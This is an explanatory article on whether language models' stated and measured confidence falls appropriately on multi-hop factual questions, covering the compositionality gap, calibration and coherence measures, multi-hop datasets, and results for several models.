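# Does a language model's confidence fall appropriately when a question combines facts it knows?

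## What are multi-hop questions, and how is a model's confidence read?

A multi-hop question requires several facts, looked up one after another. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a hop, and the number of hops is the question's depth. Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity, meaning he is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second.

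Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions like this one correctly, but they miss some even when they get the separate facts right. Researchers measure this shortfall as the compositionality gap. If a model is less reliable on two hops than on one, its confidence should be lower too. Checking this takes care, because researchers measure "confidence" in several ways and test models under different conditions.

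Whether confidence falls appropriately matters in practice because an answer doesn't show how many facts it depends on. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) break down "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" into three hops (Belfast, Northern Ireland, pound sterling), though it looks like a quick lookup. A user who gets a confident "pound sterling" can't see the two intermediate answers, and neither can an overseer who must pick which of ten thousand such answers to check. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that without well-calibrated confidence, people may trust faulty outputs or doubt accurate ones.

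### What it means to know the parts

The "Imagine" example comes from *Hopping Too Late*, for which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To test whether a model knows both facts in a question, they give it "The performer of Imagine is" and check for John Lennon, then "The spouse of John Lennon is" and check for Yoko Ono. A model that completes both correctly counts as knowing both facts. This is a weak test of knowledge, because a model that gets a fact right six times in ten will pass or fail partly by luck, but most work on the subject relies on something similar.

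A model can answer the whole question correctly without making both hops. It may have taken a shortcut, such as a memorised link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, or a guess at a famous spouse. Biran and colleagues tested for this by deleting parts of the question. If a model still produced Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", they dropped the question for that model.

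### Memory, written reasoning and documents

In the barest situation the model gives an immediate answer from memory, with no written reasoning before it. Both lookups then have to happen inside the network, as the signal passes once through its stack of layers. Biran and colleagues traced this in six open models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. The bridge entity tends to emerge in the early layers, and the second lookup starts only afterwards, in later layers that may lack the fact it needs. To check this they copied an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which in effect gives the model more layers to finish. For up to 66% of the questions a model had missed, at least one such copy produced the right answer. (That is a ceiling, because they chose the best pair of layers for each question in hindsight.)

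The bottleneck mostly goes away when the model writes a chain of thought, meaning reasoning that it sets down before its answer. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the second hop is close to an ordinary one-hop question. But writing out the reasoning creates other problems. A wrong bridge entity affects everything the model writes after it, and if the model is asked for its confidence at the end, its own argument is already in its context.

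When a model can retrieve documents, its answer depends less on memory and heavily on the search. *MuSiQue* also includes a question about the spouse of the actor who plays Vision in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. The reference answer is Jennifer Connelly. In a transcript from *A²TGPO* (2026), which trains models to use search, the model first searches for the actor and gets a page on Paul Bettany. If the search had returned the wrong page, the system could have failed regardless of what the model remembered.

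So a result from one situation is weak evidence about the others, because both the model's accuracy and the appropriate level of confidence differ. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose, as it should have, when the prompt included relevant source material. A model that is overconfident when it answers two-hop questions immediately might be well calibrated when the prompt includes documents, or its calibration might be worse.

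### Reading confidence

The simplest way to read a model's confidence is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right, which gives its stated confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried many versions of this request in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The model can give its answer and probability together, or answer first and be asked for its confidence in a second turn. It can reply with a number or pick a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to a probability using a survey of 123 people. Each version takes one or two calls and works on any model that produces text.

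The wording of the request makes a large difference to the confidence a model states. Asking for a single number gives an answer that is easy to read, but *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the model can fix on the answer it already prefers. The paper also tests prompts that have the model spread probability over several candidates. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models grade other models' text and added a warning that they had been overconfident in the past. Stated confidence moved closer to accuracy in all ten models.

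Logit confidence uses the probabilities from which a model generates text. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next one. One form of logit confidence multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. It comes free with the answer, but it measures wording along with belief: "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them, and longer answers score lower just for being long. The other form, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced as P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the word "True". Researchers often normalise it:

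confidence = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

This takes one extra short call and avoids most of the wording problem. One weakness, which Kadavath and colleagues noted from the start, is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Token probabilities can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), between 65% and 94% of the readings from two models were above 0.99.

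Access is the bigger obstacle. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read every token probability, but users of closed models get only what the vendor's interface returns. Hsiao tabulated what these interfaces return for releases up to March 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 candidate tokens at each position with their probabilities, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.0 Pro did not, and Anthropic's Claude models never have. Availability can also depend on which interface is used. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) obtained Gemini's probabilities through Google's cloud service Vertex AI when the native interface gave none. Such differences probably explain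 why *LLM-FACETS* (2026) counts OpenAI among the providers that return token probabilities while *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) counts it among those that don't.

Sampling agreement needs no such access. Put the same question to the model many times with some randomness switched on, group the answers by meaning, and take the share that agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 answers per question, used a language model to do the grouping, and left out refusals. An example in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) shows low agreement on a multi-hop question. Asked which conductor married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*, a model named Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis on three tries. The third try even had the right bridge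 entity, the cellist Jacqueline du Pré, and still gave her the wrong husband. (She married Daniel Barenboim.)

Measuring agreement requires generating 16 answers instead of one, then grouping them. Agreement shows only how consistent the answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong name 16 times gets a perfect score.

When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can use sampling instead. Tian and colleagues estimated both forms of logit confidence by drawing repeated samples and counting. The probability they report for an answer is therefore a measure of agreement across ten samples, which is easy to miss when comparing their numbers with those from other studies.

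### Scoring confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives one of three confidence levels with each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +10 points |
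| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | +20 points |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 40% | −20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign and weighting each row by its number of answers:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.15

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus overall accuracy, here 70% − 63% = 7 points. It is smaller than the ECE because it keeps the sign of each gap, so the last row, where confidence is below accuracy, cancels part of the other two.

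Discrimination is a separate property: whether the model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The table has 63 right answers and 37 wrong ones, which gives 2,331 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,260 pairs and ties in 721, so the AUROC is (1,260 + 360.5) / 2,331, or about 0.70.

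Both measures are needed because a model can be perfectly calibrated while its confidence is useless for picking out errors. If a model gets 63 of 100 questions right and gives 63% confidence on every one, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. Matta and colleagues object to calibration as a sole criterion for this reason, and add that calibration always depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions have one hop and the model gets 40 right, and the other 50 have two hops and it gets 23 right. A constant 63% is then 17 points too low on the one-hop questions and 17 points too high on the two-hop ones, yet the pooled ECE is still zero. Calibration at each depth, measured separately for one-hop, two-hop and deeper questions, is therefore a much stricter requirement than pooled calibration.

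Language models tend to be overconfident. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six question sets. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard tasks, and on easy ones the models were often underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It probably occurs because difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. If extra hops act like other kinds of difficulty, overconfidence should grow with the number of hops.

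Researchers have not settled on a ranking of the methods. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for the sampled answer probability. Matta and colleagues found the opposite order for a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. Sampling agreement had a calibration error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825. Stated confidence and P(True) both had errors of 0.7 or more and AUROCs below 0.6, because nearly all their scores were at the extremes. Confidence stuck near 100% gives a low calibration error only when the model is usually right, so question difficulty may account for much of the disagreement.

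The two error figures aren't strictly comparable, and differences of a few hundredths between papers mean very little. Matta and colleagues square the gaps before averaging and then take the root, which penalises large gaps more. The number of confidence bins also changes the result, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such choices can change how methods rank.

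### The question sets

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of multi-hop questions. HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions that online workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from templates, each with its chain of facts attached. MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi and colleagues built them by combining single-hop questions, then filtered them so that no later hop can be answered without the earlier ones.

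The filter was a response to shortcuts. One HotpotQA question seems to require finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* (Kurt Vonnegut) and then which satirical novel made him famous. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first hop. All three sets come with paragraphs like these, which an experimenter must leave out to test answers from memory. Leaving them out removes this kind of shortcut, but a model can still use shortcuts it has memorised.

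MuSiQue is the best of the three datasets for studying depth, but it has few questions with many hops. *ConRAG* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions in its validation set. Spread over ten confidence bins, the 405 four-hop answers would average about 40 per bin. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) describes HotpotQA's questions as two-hop, so that dataset can't show a trend. 2WikiMultihopQA goes up to four hops, but its four-hop questions are of a different type, which adds a comparison to the extra lookups ("Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?"). Papers also define "hop" differently. Trivedi and colleagues count reasoning steps, as in the "Imagine" example, whereas *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate texts a reader needs. By the survey's definition, the same question would have only one hop if a single paragraph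 mentioned both Lennon's song and his wife.

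## How much should confidence fall when facts are chained?

To judge whether a model's confidence falls by the right amount, researchers need a standard to compare it with, and probability theory provides most of one. Suppose a model isn't certain who performed "Imagine" when it answers the question about the performer's spouse. Its probability for Yoko Ono should then add up one term for every performer it considers possible:

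P(Yoko Ono) = sum over performers b of P(b performed "Imagine") × P(b's spouse is Yoko Ono, given that b performed it)

This is the law of total probability, with the candidate bridge entities as the cases. If the model rules out Yoko Ono as the spouse of anyone but John Lennon, every term except his is zero, and the sum reduces to a product:

P(answer right) = P(first hop right) × P(second hop right, given that the first is)

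Matta and colleagues use this product rule to test coherence. Probabilities are coherent if they can all come from a single probability distribution, which is impossible if they break the rule.

If a model is 95% confident of each hop, multiplying gives 90% for two hops, 86% for three and 81% for four, so its confidence should fall by four or five points with each extra hop. But the product is reliable only if the model's confidence in each hop is accurate. The table shows a model that is 95% confident of each hop and multiplies correctly, but gets only 80% of hops right, with independent errors across hops.

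| Hops | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 2 | 90% | 64% | 26 points |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 35 points |
| 4 | 81% | 41% | 40 points |

This model's confidence follows the product rule exactly but is still 40 points too high at four hops, because its overconfidence about single facts compounds. So when overconfidence grows with the number of hops, the cause may be overconfidence about single facts rather than poor handling of chains.

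### When the hops depend on each other

The second factor in the product is the probability that the second hop is right, given that the first is. Researchers often instead ask the model who performed "Imagine", separately ask it who John Lennon's spouse is, and multiply its two confidences. This is correct only if the hops are independent.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents. It estimates how likely an agent is to have completed its task by multiplying confidences in smaller claims. It also derives limits, called the Fréchet bounds, that hold even if the claims aren't independent. The probability that all the claims are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely claim. It also can't fall below zero or below the sum of the separate probabilities minus (number of claims − 1).

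For two hops with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 of being correct, the probability that both are correct lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and the product is 0.72. It is 0.7 if the hops never fail together, so that their failures add up to 30%, and 0.8 if the second hop fails whenever the first does. With four hops at 0.95, the range is wider, from 0.80 to 0.95, and the product of 0.81 is near the bottom of it.

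Confidence should fall only so far, because doubt about a conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces this lower bound to work by the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams. A model that is 95% sure of each of four facts should be at least 80% sure of what follows from them, so 60% is too low unless the model has some further reason for doubt.

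King and colleagues note that when parts overlap or tend to succeed together, the product counts the same uncertainty more than once and comes out too low. Multi-hop questions probably behave this way, since an obscure singer tends to have an obscure spouse. If a model gets every hop right on the famous half of a question set and 60% of hops right on the obscure half, its accuracy per hop is 80%, and squaring that gives 64%. Its actual two-hop accuracy is the average of 100% and 36%, which is 68%. Researchers can avoid this error by multiplying within each question before averaging.

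### Being sure of a fact and being sure of an answer

So far the calculation has concerned credence, the degree of belief in a proposition such as "Yoko Ono was the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'". A user instead wants to know the chance that the model's answer is right. For an ideal reasoner the two are the same, because it always gives the answer that follows from the facts. If it is 99% sure of each of two facts, it is about 98% sure of the conclusion, so it loses almost no confidence by combining facts it knows.

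A reasoner that makes mistakes is in a different position. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, imagines someone who starts from a well-justified belief and makes a very long series of simple, valid deductions. By standard probability theory the conclusion is at least as probable as the starting point. Schechter argues that the thinker should still lose a little confidence at every step, because a slip somewhere along the way is likely. (David Hume made a similar point about mathematicians, whose knowledge "degenerates into probability".)

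One reply, modelled on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of knowledge, is that such self-doubt undermines only the thinker's belief that the conclusion is justified, not the thinker's belief in the conclusion itself. Schechter answers with a case from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates a heading, then learns that the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair reasoning. The pilot should trust the heading less even if the arithmetic was correct, so evidence about the reasoner matters as well as evidence about the subject.

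For a language model the amount of self-doubt doesn't have to be a guess, because researchers can measure how often it fails to combine facts it has. That adds a factor:

P(answer right) = P(both facts right) × P(combined answer right, given that both facts are)

Confidence in a combined answer should be the chance that the model has both facts right, multiplied by one minus the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of combined questions the model gets wrong despite having both facts right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of having both facts right and, when it has them, answers 60% of combined questions correctly. Its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54, so a stated confidence of 90% is 36 points too high. 90% would be the right confidence for the answer that follows from the model's two facts, but the model often gives a different answer.

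The way models learn does not force their immediate answers to agree with the sum over bridge entities. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski (2023) studied models whose training data showed only neighbouring variables together, as when one text links a song to its singer and another links the singer to a spouse. For a simple model of this kind, Prystawski proved that estimates made through the intermediate variables are less biased than direct ones. So the factor for failed combination and the appropriate fall in confidence should both depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

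It is unclear how the factor changes with depth. If each of the two links in a three-hop question had an independent 60% chance of success, and each hop had a 95% chance, the whole chain would succeed about 31% of the time (0.95³ × 0.6²). Failures may well not repeat so regularly, so researchers have to measure the factor at each depth.

### When a combined question deserves more confidence

The product rule assumes that only the correct bridge leads to the correct answer, which is often false. For the earlier question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, a model might put 40% on Belfast, 30% on London, 10% on Glasgow and 20% on Dublin. If it knows which currency each city uses, it should be 80% confident in pound sterling, which is the result of the full sum over bridges. The product rule gives 40% because it counts only the route through Belfast.

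Shortcuts can also raise a model's accuracy above the chance that it has both facts right. Suppose a model has both facts right for half of its questions and answers 90% of those correctly. It also answers 40% of the rest correctly, through memorised links and guesses at common answers. Its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.20 = 65%, although it has both facts right for only 50% of the questions. Matta and colleagues avoid this issue by counting a multi-hop answer as right only if both hops are right. Benchmarks and users usually check only the final answer.

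When a model is confidently wrong about the bridge entity, the combined question can deserve more confidence than the second hop would if the model knew the true bridge. Matta and colleagues argue that this can never happen, since the second hop is only part of the work, but their argument fails in this case.

Suppose a model is 95% sure that a famous singer performed a certain song and 98% sure whom that singer married. If asked who the song's performer married, it should be about 93% confident in its answer. But the performer was actually a little-known folk singer, which the model had considered 5% likely. When told this and asked for the folk singer's spouse, the model can only guess, with 20% confidence. Its confidence falls from 93% to 20% on a question that looks easier because the two answers are about different people's spouses. All these numbers come from one coherent distribution.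 Coherence would rule out such a drop only if the second-hop answer were right in every situation where the combined answer is right.

Some of the violations that Matta and colleagues report for sampling agreement, on 31% of questions, may therefore be coherent responses to a wrong bridge. Their product test has the same weakness. In the example, it multiplies the 5% for the true performer by the 20% for the spouse, gets 1%, and compares that with 93%. The limit does hold when only the true bridge could lead to the answer the model chose. Keeping only questions whose first hop the model answers correctly would remove many false alarms, but not those where doubt about the bridge remains.

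The model in this example was 95% sure of the wrong singer, a fault that a coherence test can't detect.

### What "appropriately" means

A model can also be coherent by being certain of everything, since 1 × 1 = 1. Dragonevskiy found a 7-billion-parameter model that came close to this, with near-zero incoherence and near-maximal confidence on most items. To tell whether confidence falls far enough, researchers have to compare it with accuracy separately at each depth.

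Consider a test set in which half the questions have one hop, with 90% accuracy, and half have three hops, with 50% accuracy. Here are three ways a model could assign confidence:

| How the model assigns confidence | One hop (90% right) | Three hops (50% right) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every question | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Eight points too high throughout | 98% | 58% | 40 points |
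| By depth alone | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A constant confidence of 70% has a pooled calibration error of zero, like the constant 63% in the earlier example, yet it is 20 points off at each depth. Matta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the questions a model gets wrong, but that group is an unfair test because its accuracy is zero by definition. Depth is a fair way to divide questions because it is fixed before the model answers.

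"Appropriately" can then mean three things, each with its own test:

- **Level.** At each depth, confidence matches accuracy.
- **Fall.** Between one depth and another, confidence drops by as many points as accuracy does.
- **Ranking.** Among questions of the same depth, right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

If a model's confidence is at the right level at every depth, it also falls by the right amount. The fall is still worth reporting separately because it shows what kind of correction a model needs. A model that is eight points too confident at every depth has the right fall, so subtracting eight points corrects it. A model that stays at 70% confidence as its accuracy falls needs a different correction at each depth.

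Ranking needs its own test because a model that assigns confidence by depth alone gets the other two exactly right. With 50 questions at each depth, such a model has a pooled AUROC of about 0.74, but its AUROC within each depth is 0.5, or chance. The pooled figure is above chance only because the model assigns lower confidence to three-hop questions, which are harder.

### Do coherence rules apply to language models?

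Calling a model's confidence incoherent suggests that it ought to be coherent, which is open to dispute. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out two objections. The first is that language models learn from text that contradicts itself, so a model that has learned its data well should contradict itself too. The second is that the probabilities a model computes are for the next token and are not degrees of belief in a proposition.

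Hofweber and colleagues answer the second objection by defining a model's credence in a claim p. When the model is asked "Is it the case that p?", its credence is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, divided by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. This is close to the normalised P(True) score. They concede the first objection for models that have only learned to predict text. But developers usually go on to train models to be truthful, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that a system that aims at truth should have coherent credences.

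Their argument relies on a result by the philosopher James Joyce. Score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add up the scores (this is the Brier score, and lower is better). For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose a model gives 60% to "Lennon performed 'Imagine'" and 80% to the longer claim that he performed it and married Yoko Ono. The longer claim can't be the more probable one. Moving both to 70% helps in every case:

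| What is true | Score at 60% and 80% | Score at 70% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Only the shorter claim | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Neither claim | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Dragonevskiy extends the result to partial repairs. Moving to the nearest values that satisfy only some of the coherence rules still improves the score in every possible world, though the improvement may be small and the new values may still be badly wrong.

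The reply is strongest for an idealised truthful model. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what raters believe instead of what is true. They add that a model under both kinds of training faces competing demands, so if it is incoherent, it is hard to tell whether it has made a reasoning error or has accurately learned the contradictions in its data.

Dragonevskiy shows how a model that learns its training text well can still give incoherent probabilities. In a hypothetical case, half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 70% write formally, and of those who deny it, 70% write casually. A perfect text predictor will give the claim 70% after a formal prompt and 30% after a casual one. Someone could sell the model a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents, buy the same bet back for 30 cents, and make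 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. More data or a larger model doesn't remove the problem. Dragonevskiy argues that a user's choice of wording carries no evidence about whether the claim is true, in response to the possible objection that the predictor is rational because style really is evidence about the author.

This affects multi-hop tests because the single hops and the combined question are separate prompts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies the same betting theory to language models in general, recommends giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role. Matta and colleagues are stricter. They argue that someone asked about rain in one conversation, and about rain and cold in another, still has to obey the rules of probability. The two positions are compatible,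 since a test can apply the rules across conversations and still keep the role and wording constant.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the evidence that models have credences inconclusive, and they argue that the usual measurements might miss credences even if they exist. A stated confidence is one random draw from several the model could have given. Sampling agreement depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A one-token answer with a probability of 70% and a single rival appears in 70% of samples at a temperature of 1, but in about 84% at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest that 1, the usual value in training, is the least arbitrary choice. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5, and they state that they have to assume the samples reflect the model's beliefs.

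The tests of level, fall and ranking are still useful if a model's stated confidence doesn't express a belief, because they compare that number with how often answers are right. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the number to be accurate either way. The doubt matters more for the product rule, because it is hard to call a violation irrational if the model has no credences. The size of the violation can still be informative.

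Language models often violate the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models' errors are systematic and resemble human ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee against models' forecasts of stock returns. Incoherence grew when the events had richer logical relations, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

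Many violations are small, however. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) estimated probabilities from the internal states of 12 models. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements it tested were exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. A gap of that size between a model's confidence on a combined question and the product of its confidences on the separate facts means little, but a gap of 36 points would matter.

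Even a large gap doesn't show which number is wrong. Suppose a model gives an answer 80% directly but 60% when it averages over the possible bridges. Either figure could be accurate, even though a bettor could take up to a sixth of the model's starting money for certain, according to a formula in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026). Such gaps can still help locate errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the rule behind the sum over bridge entities. The most coherent model scored about 4.5 times better than the least coherent. Models were more likely to be wrong on items where their incoherence persisted.

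## How often do models fail to combine facts they know?

The compositionality gap determines how far confidence in a combined answer should fall below confidence in the separate facts. Measured gaps range from 7% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences between tests. The same model can have a gap near either end of the range, depending on the questions and whether it writes out its reasoning.

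Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed to combine hops that they could answer separately. Karmim, Martí and colleagues note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters. Press and colleagues narrowed it by having the model write and answer follow-up questions, such as "Who performed 'Imagine'?", before answering the main question.

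### Removing the shortcuts

Models may have answered some of those early questions correctly without combining two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked a test set by Press and colleagues that asks, for instance, for the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found at least one document mentioning both the celebrity and the answer for 85% of the 8,693 questions. The share was 100% for questions about capital cities and 21% for questions about a country's name in Urdu. Models could have memorised the link between celebrity and answer from such documents, and if any did, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

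Yang and colleagues then built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions, to rule this out. They dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped questions whose bridge entity could be guessed from the first entity's name, as the United States can be from "University of Washington". For each model, they removed questions that it could answer with the first entity deleted, a check they took from Biran and colleagues. They also removed replies in which the model wrote down the bridge entity before answering.

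On questions that combined two facts it knew, GPT-4o gave the right immediate answer 7.6% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. These were the best of 41 models, so every model failed on more than 90% of such questions. Models scored about three times as high on average on a comparison set with the same mix of question types but no safeguards against shortcuts.

The results behind that average vary widely with the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o combined 84.5% of the pairs of facts it knew when the bridge was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, and 4,484 of those ask who won something, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year a person was born. The average is therefore close to the score on these awkward year-based questions, while the country score is based on at most 166 questions.

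The split matters more than the average for judging confidence, because the number of hops alone can't determine the right level. A model that lowered its confidence by the same factor on every two-hop question would be far too confident about years or far too doubtful about countries.

Searching documents leaves some doubt, because most companies don't publish their training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but never in the same document as the other fact in its pair. To show the models how to combine facts, the training data also included questions and answers that combined the facts in 450 other invented pairs. All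 four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts and could combine them when they reasoned in writing. When they answered immediately, they did no better than chance on the 243 pairs whose combined questions were not in the training data.

The models did better when the researchers relaxed the conditions. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, gave some correct immediate answers if both facts had been in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also succeeded when only the first fact was invented. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it got over 99% of the invented first hops right, about 65% of the natural second hops, and about 20% of the combined questions. No document in its original training could have linked the fictional person to the answer,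 so models can combine facts without writing anything down, though they do so unreliably. If all the correct answers came from questions whose second hop the model knew, it combined about 30% of the facts it had (20 / 65), a gap of about 70%.

### Larger and newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how the gap changes with model size. They gave each model ten worked examples and then a bare input, such as a book title, for which it had to produce the author's birth year. On four tasks with 100 items each, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), with no further improvement beyond 70 billion. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, far below its 92% on SOCRATES. This is partly to be expected, since two of the four tasks aren't about facts of this kind (one is to add 100 to a number and double it), and the researchers didn't filter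 out shortcuts.

More recent models are considerably better at immediate answers. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right on a set that chains facts through numbers. GPT-4, from 2023, got 10% and 4%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. A typical question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year found by adding an element's atomic number to 1900. Hardly any text would mention the element and the laureate together, so shortcuts are unlikely.

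Gemini's scores depended on filler tokens. The prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information about the answer but give the network more positions to compute before replying. Without them, Gemini got 46% and 18%. Scores also depended on which facts were used. With filler, Claude Opus 4 went from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions when the set was limited to better-known facts. Gemini's answers may not all have been immediate. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so the test began the model's reply for it and marked a response wrong if the interface returned any reasoning. Reasoning that the interface failed to report would have inflated the scores. The scores are also plain accuracies, so some wrong answers may come from facts the model didn't know.

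In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra, then a new OpenAI model, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 hand-written prompts that told the model to answer immediately. The interface reported no reasoning in any of the 540 samples from each model, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Four of the prompts are versions of one question, each adding one lookup to the start of the previous version. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description of the city.

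| Starting point | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, then its farthest-downstream capital | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, then the longest river through it | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, then his birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two to three. These hop counts include the step of counting the letters.

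This is a rough estimate, as Subramani acknowledges. Each row is a single question asked 20 or 50 times, which shows how consistently a model answers that question but little about how it does on other questions of the same depth. Subramani also picked these examples because they were instructive. Still, the last row is hard to explain by missing knowledge. Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it had to recall the birthplace first.

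### How the gap grows with depth

If combining facts failed independently at each link, the two-hop gap would be enough to predict the gap at any depth. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, provide a way to check. They sorted questions from MQuAKE, a set with chains of two to four hops, by whether a model got the whole question and every single hop right. Their counts imply these compositionality gaps:

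| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

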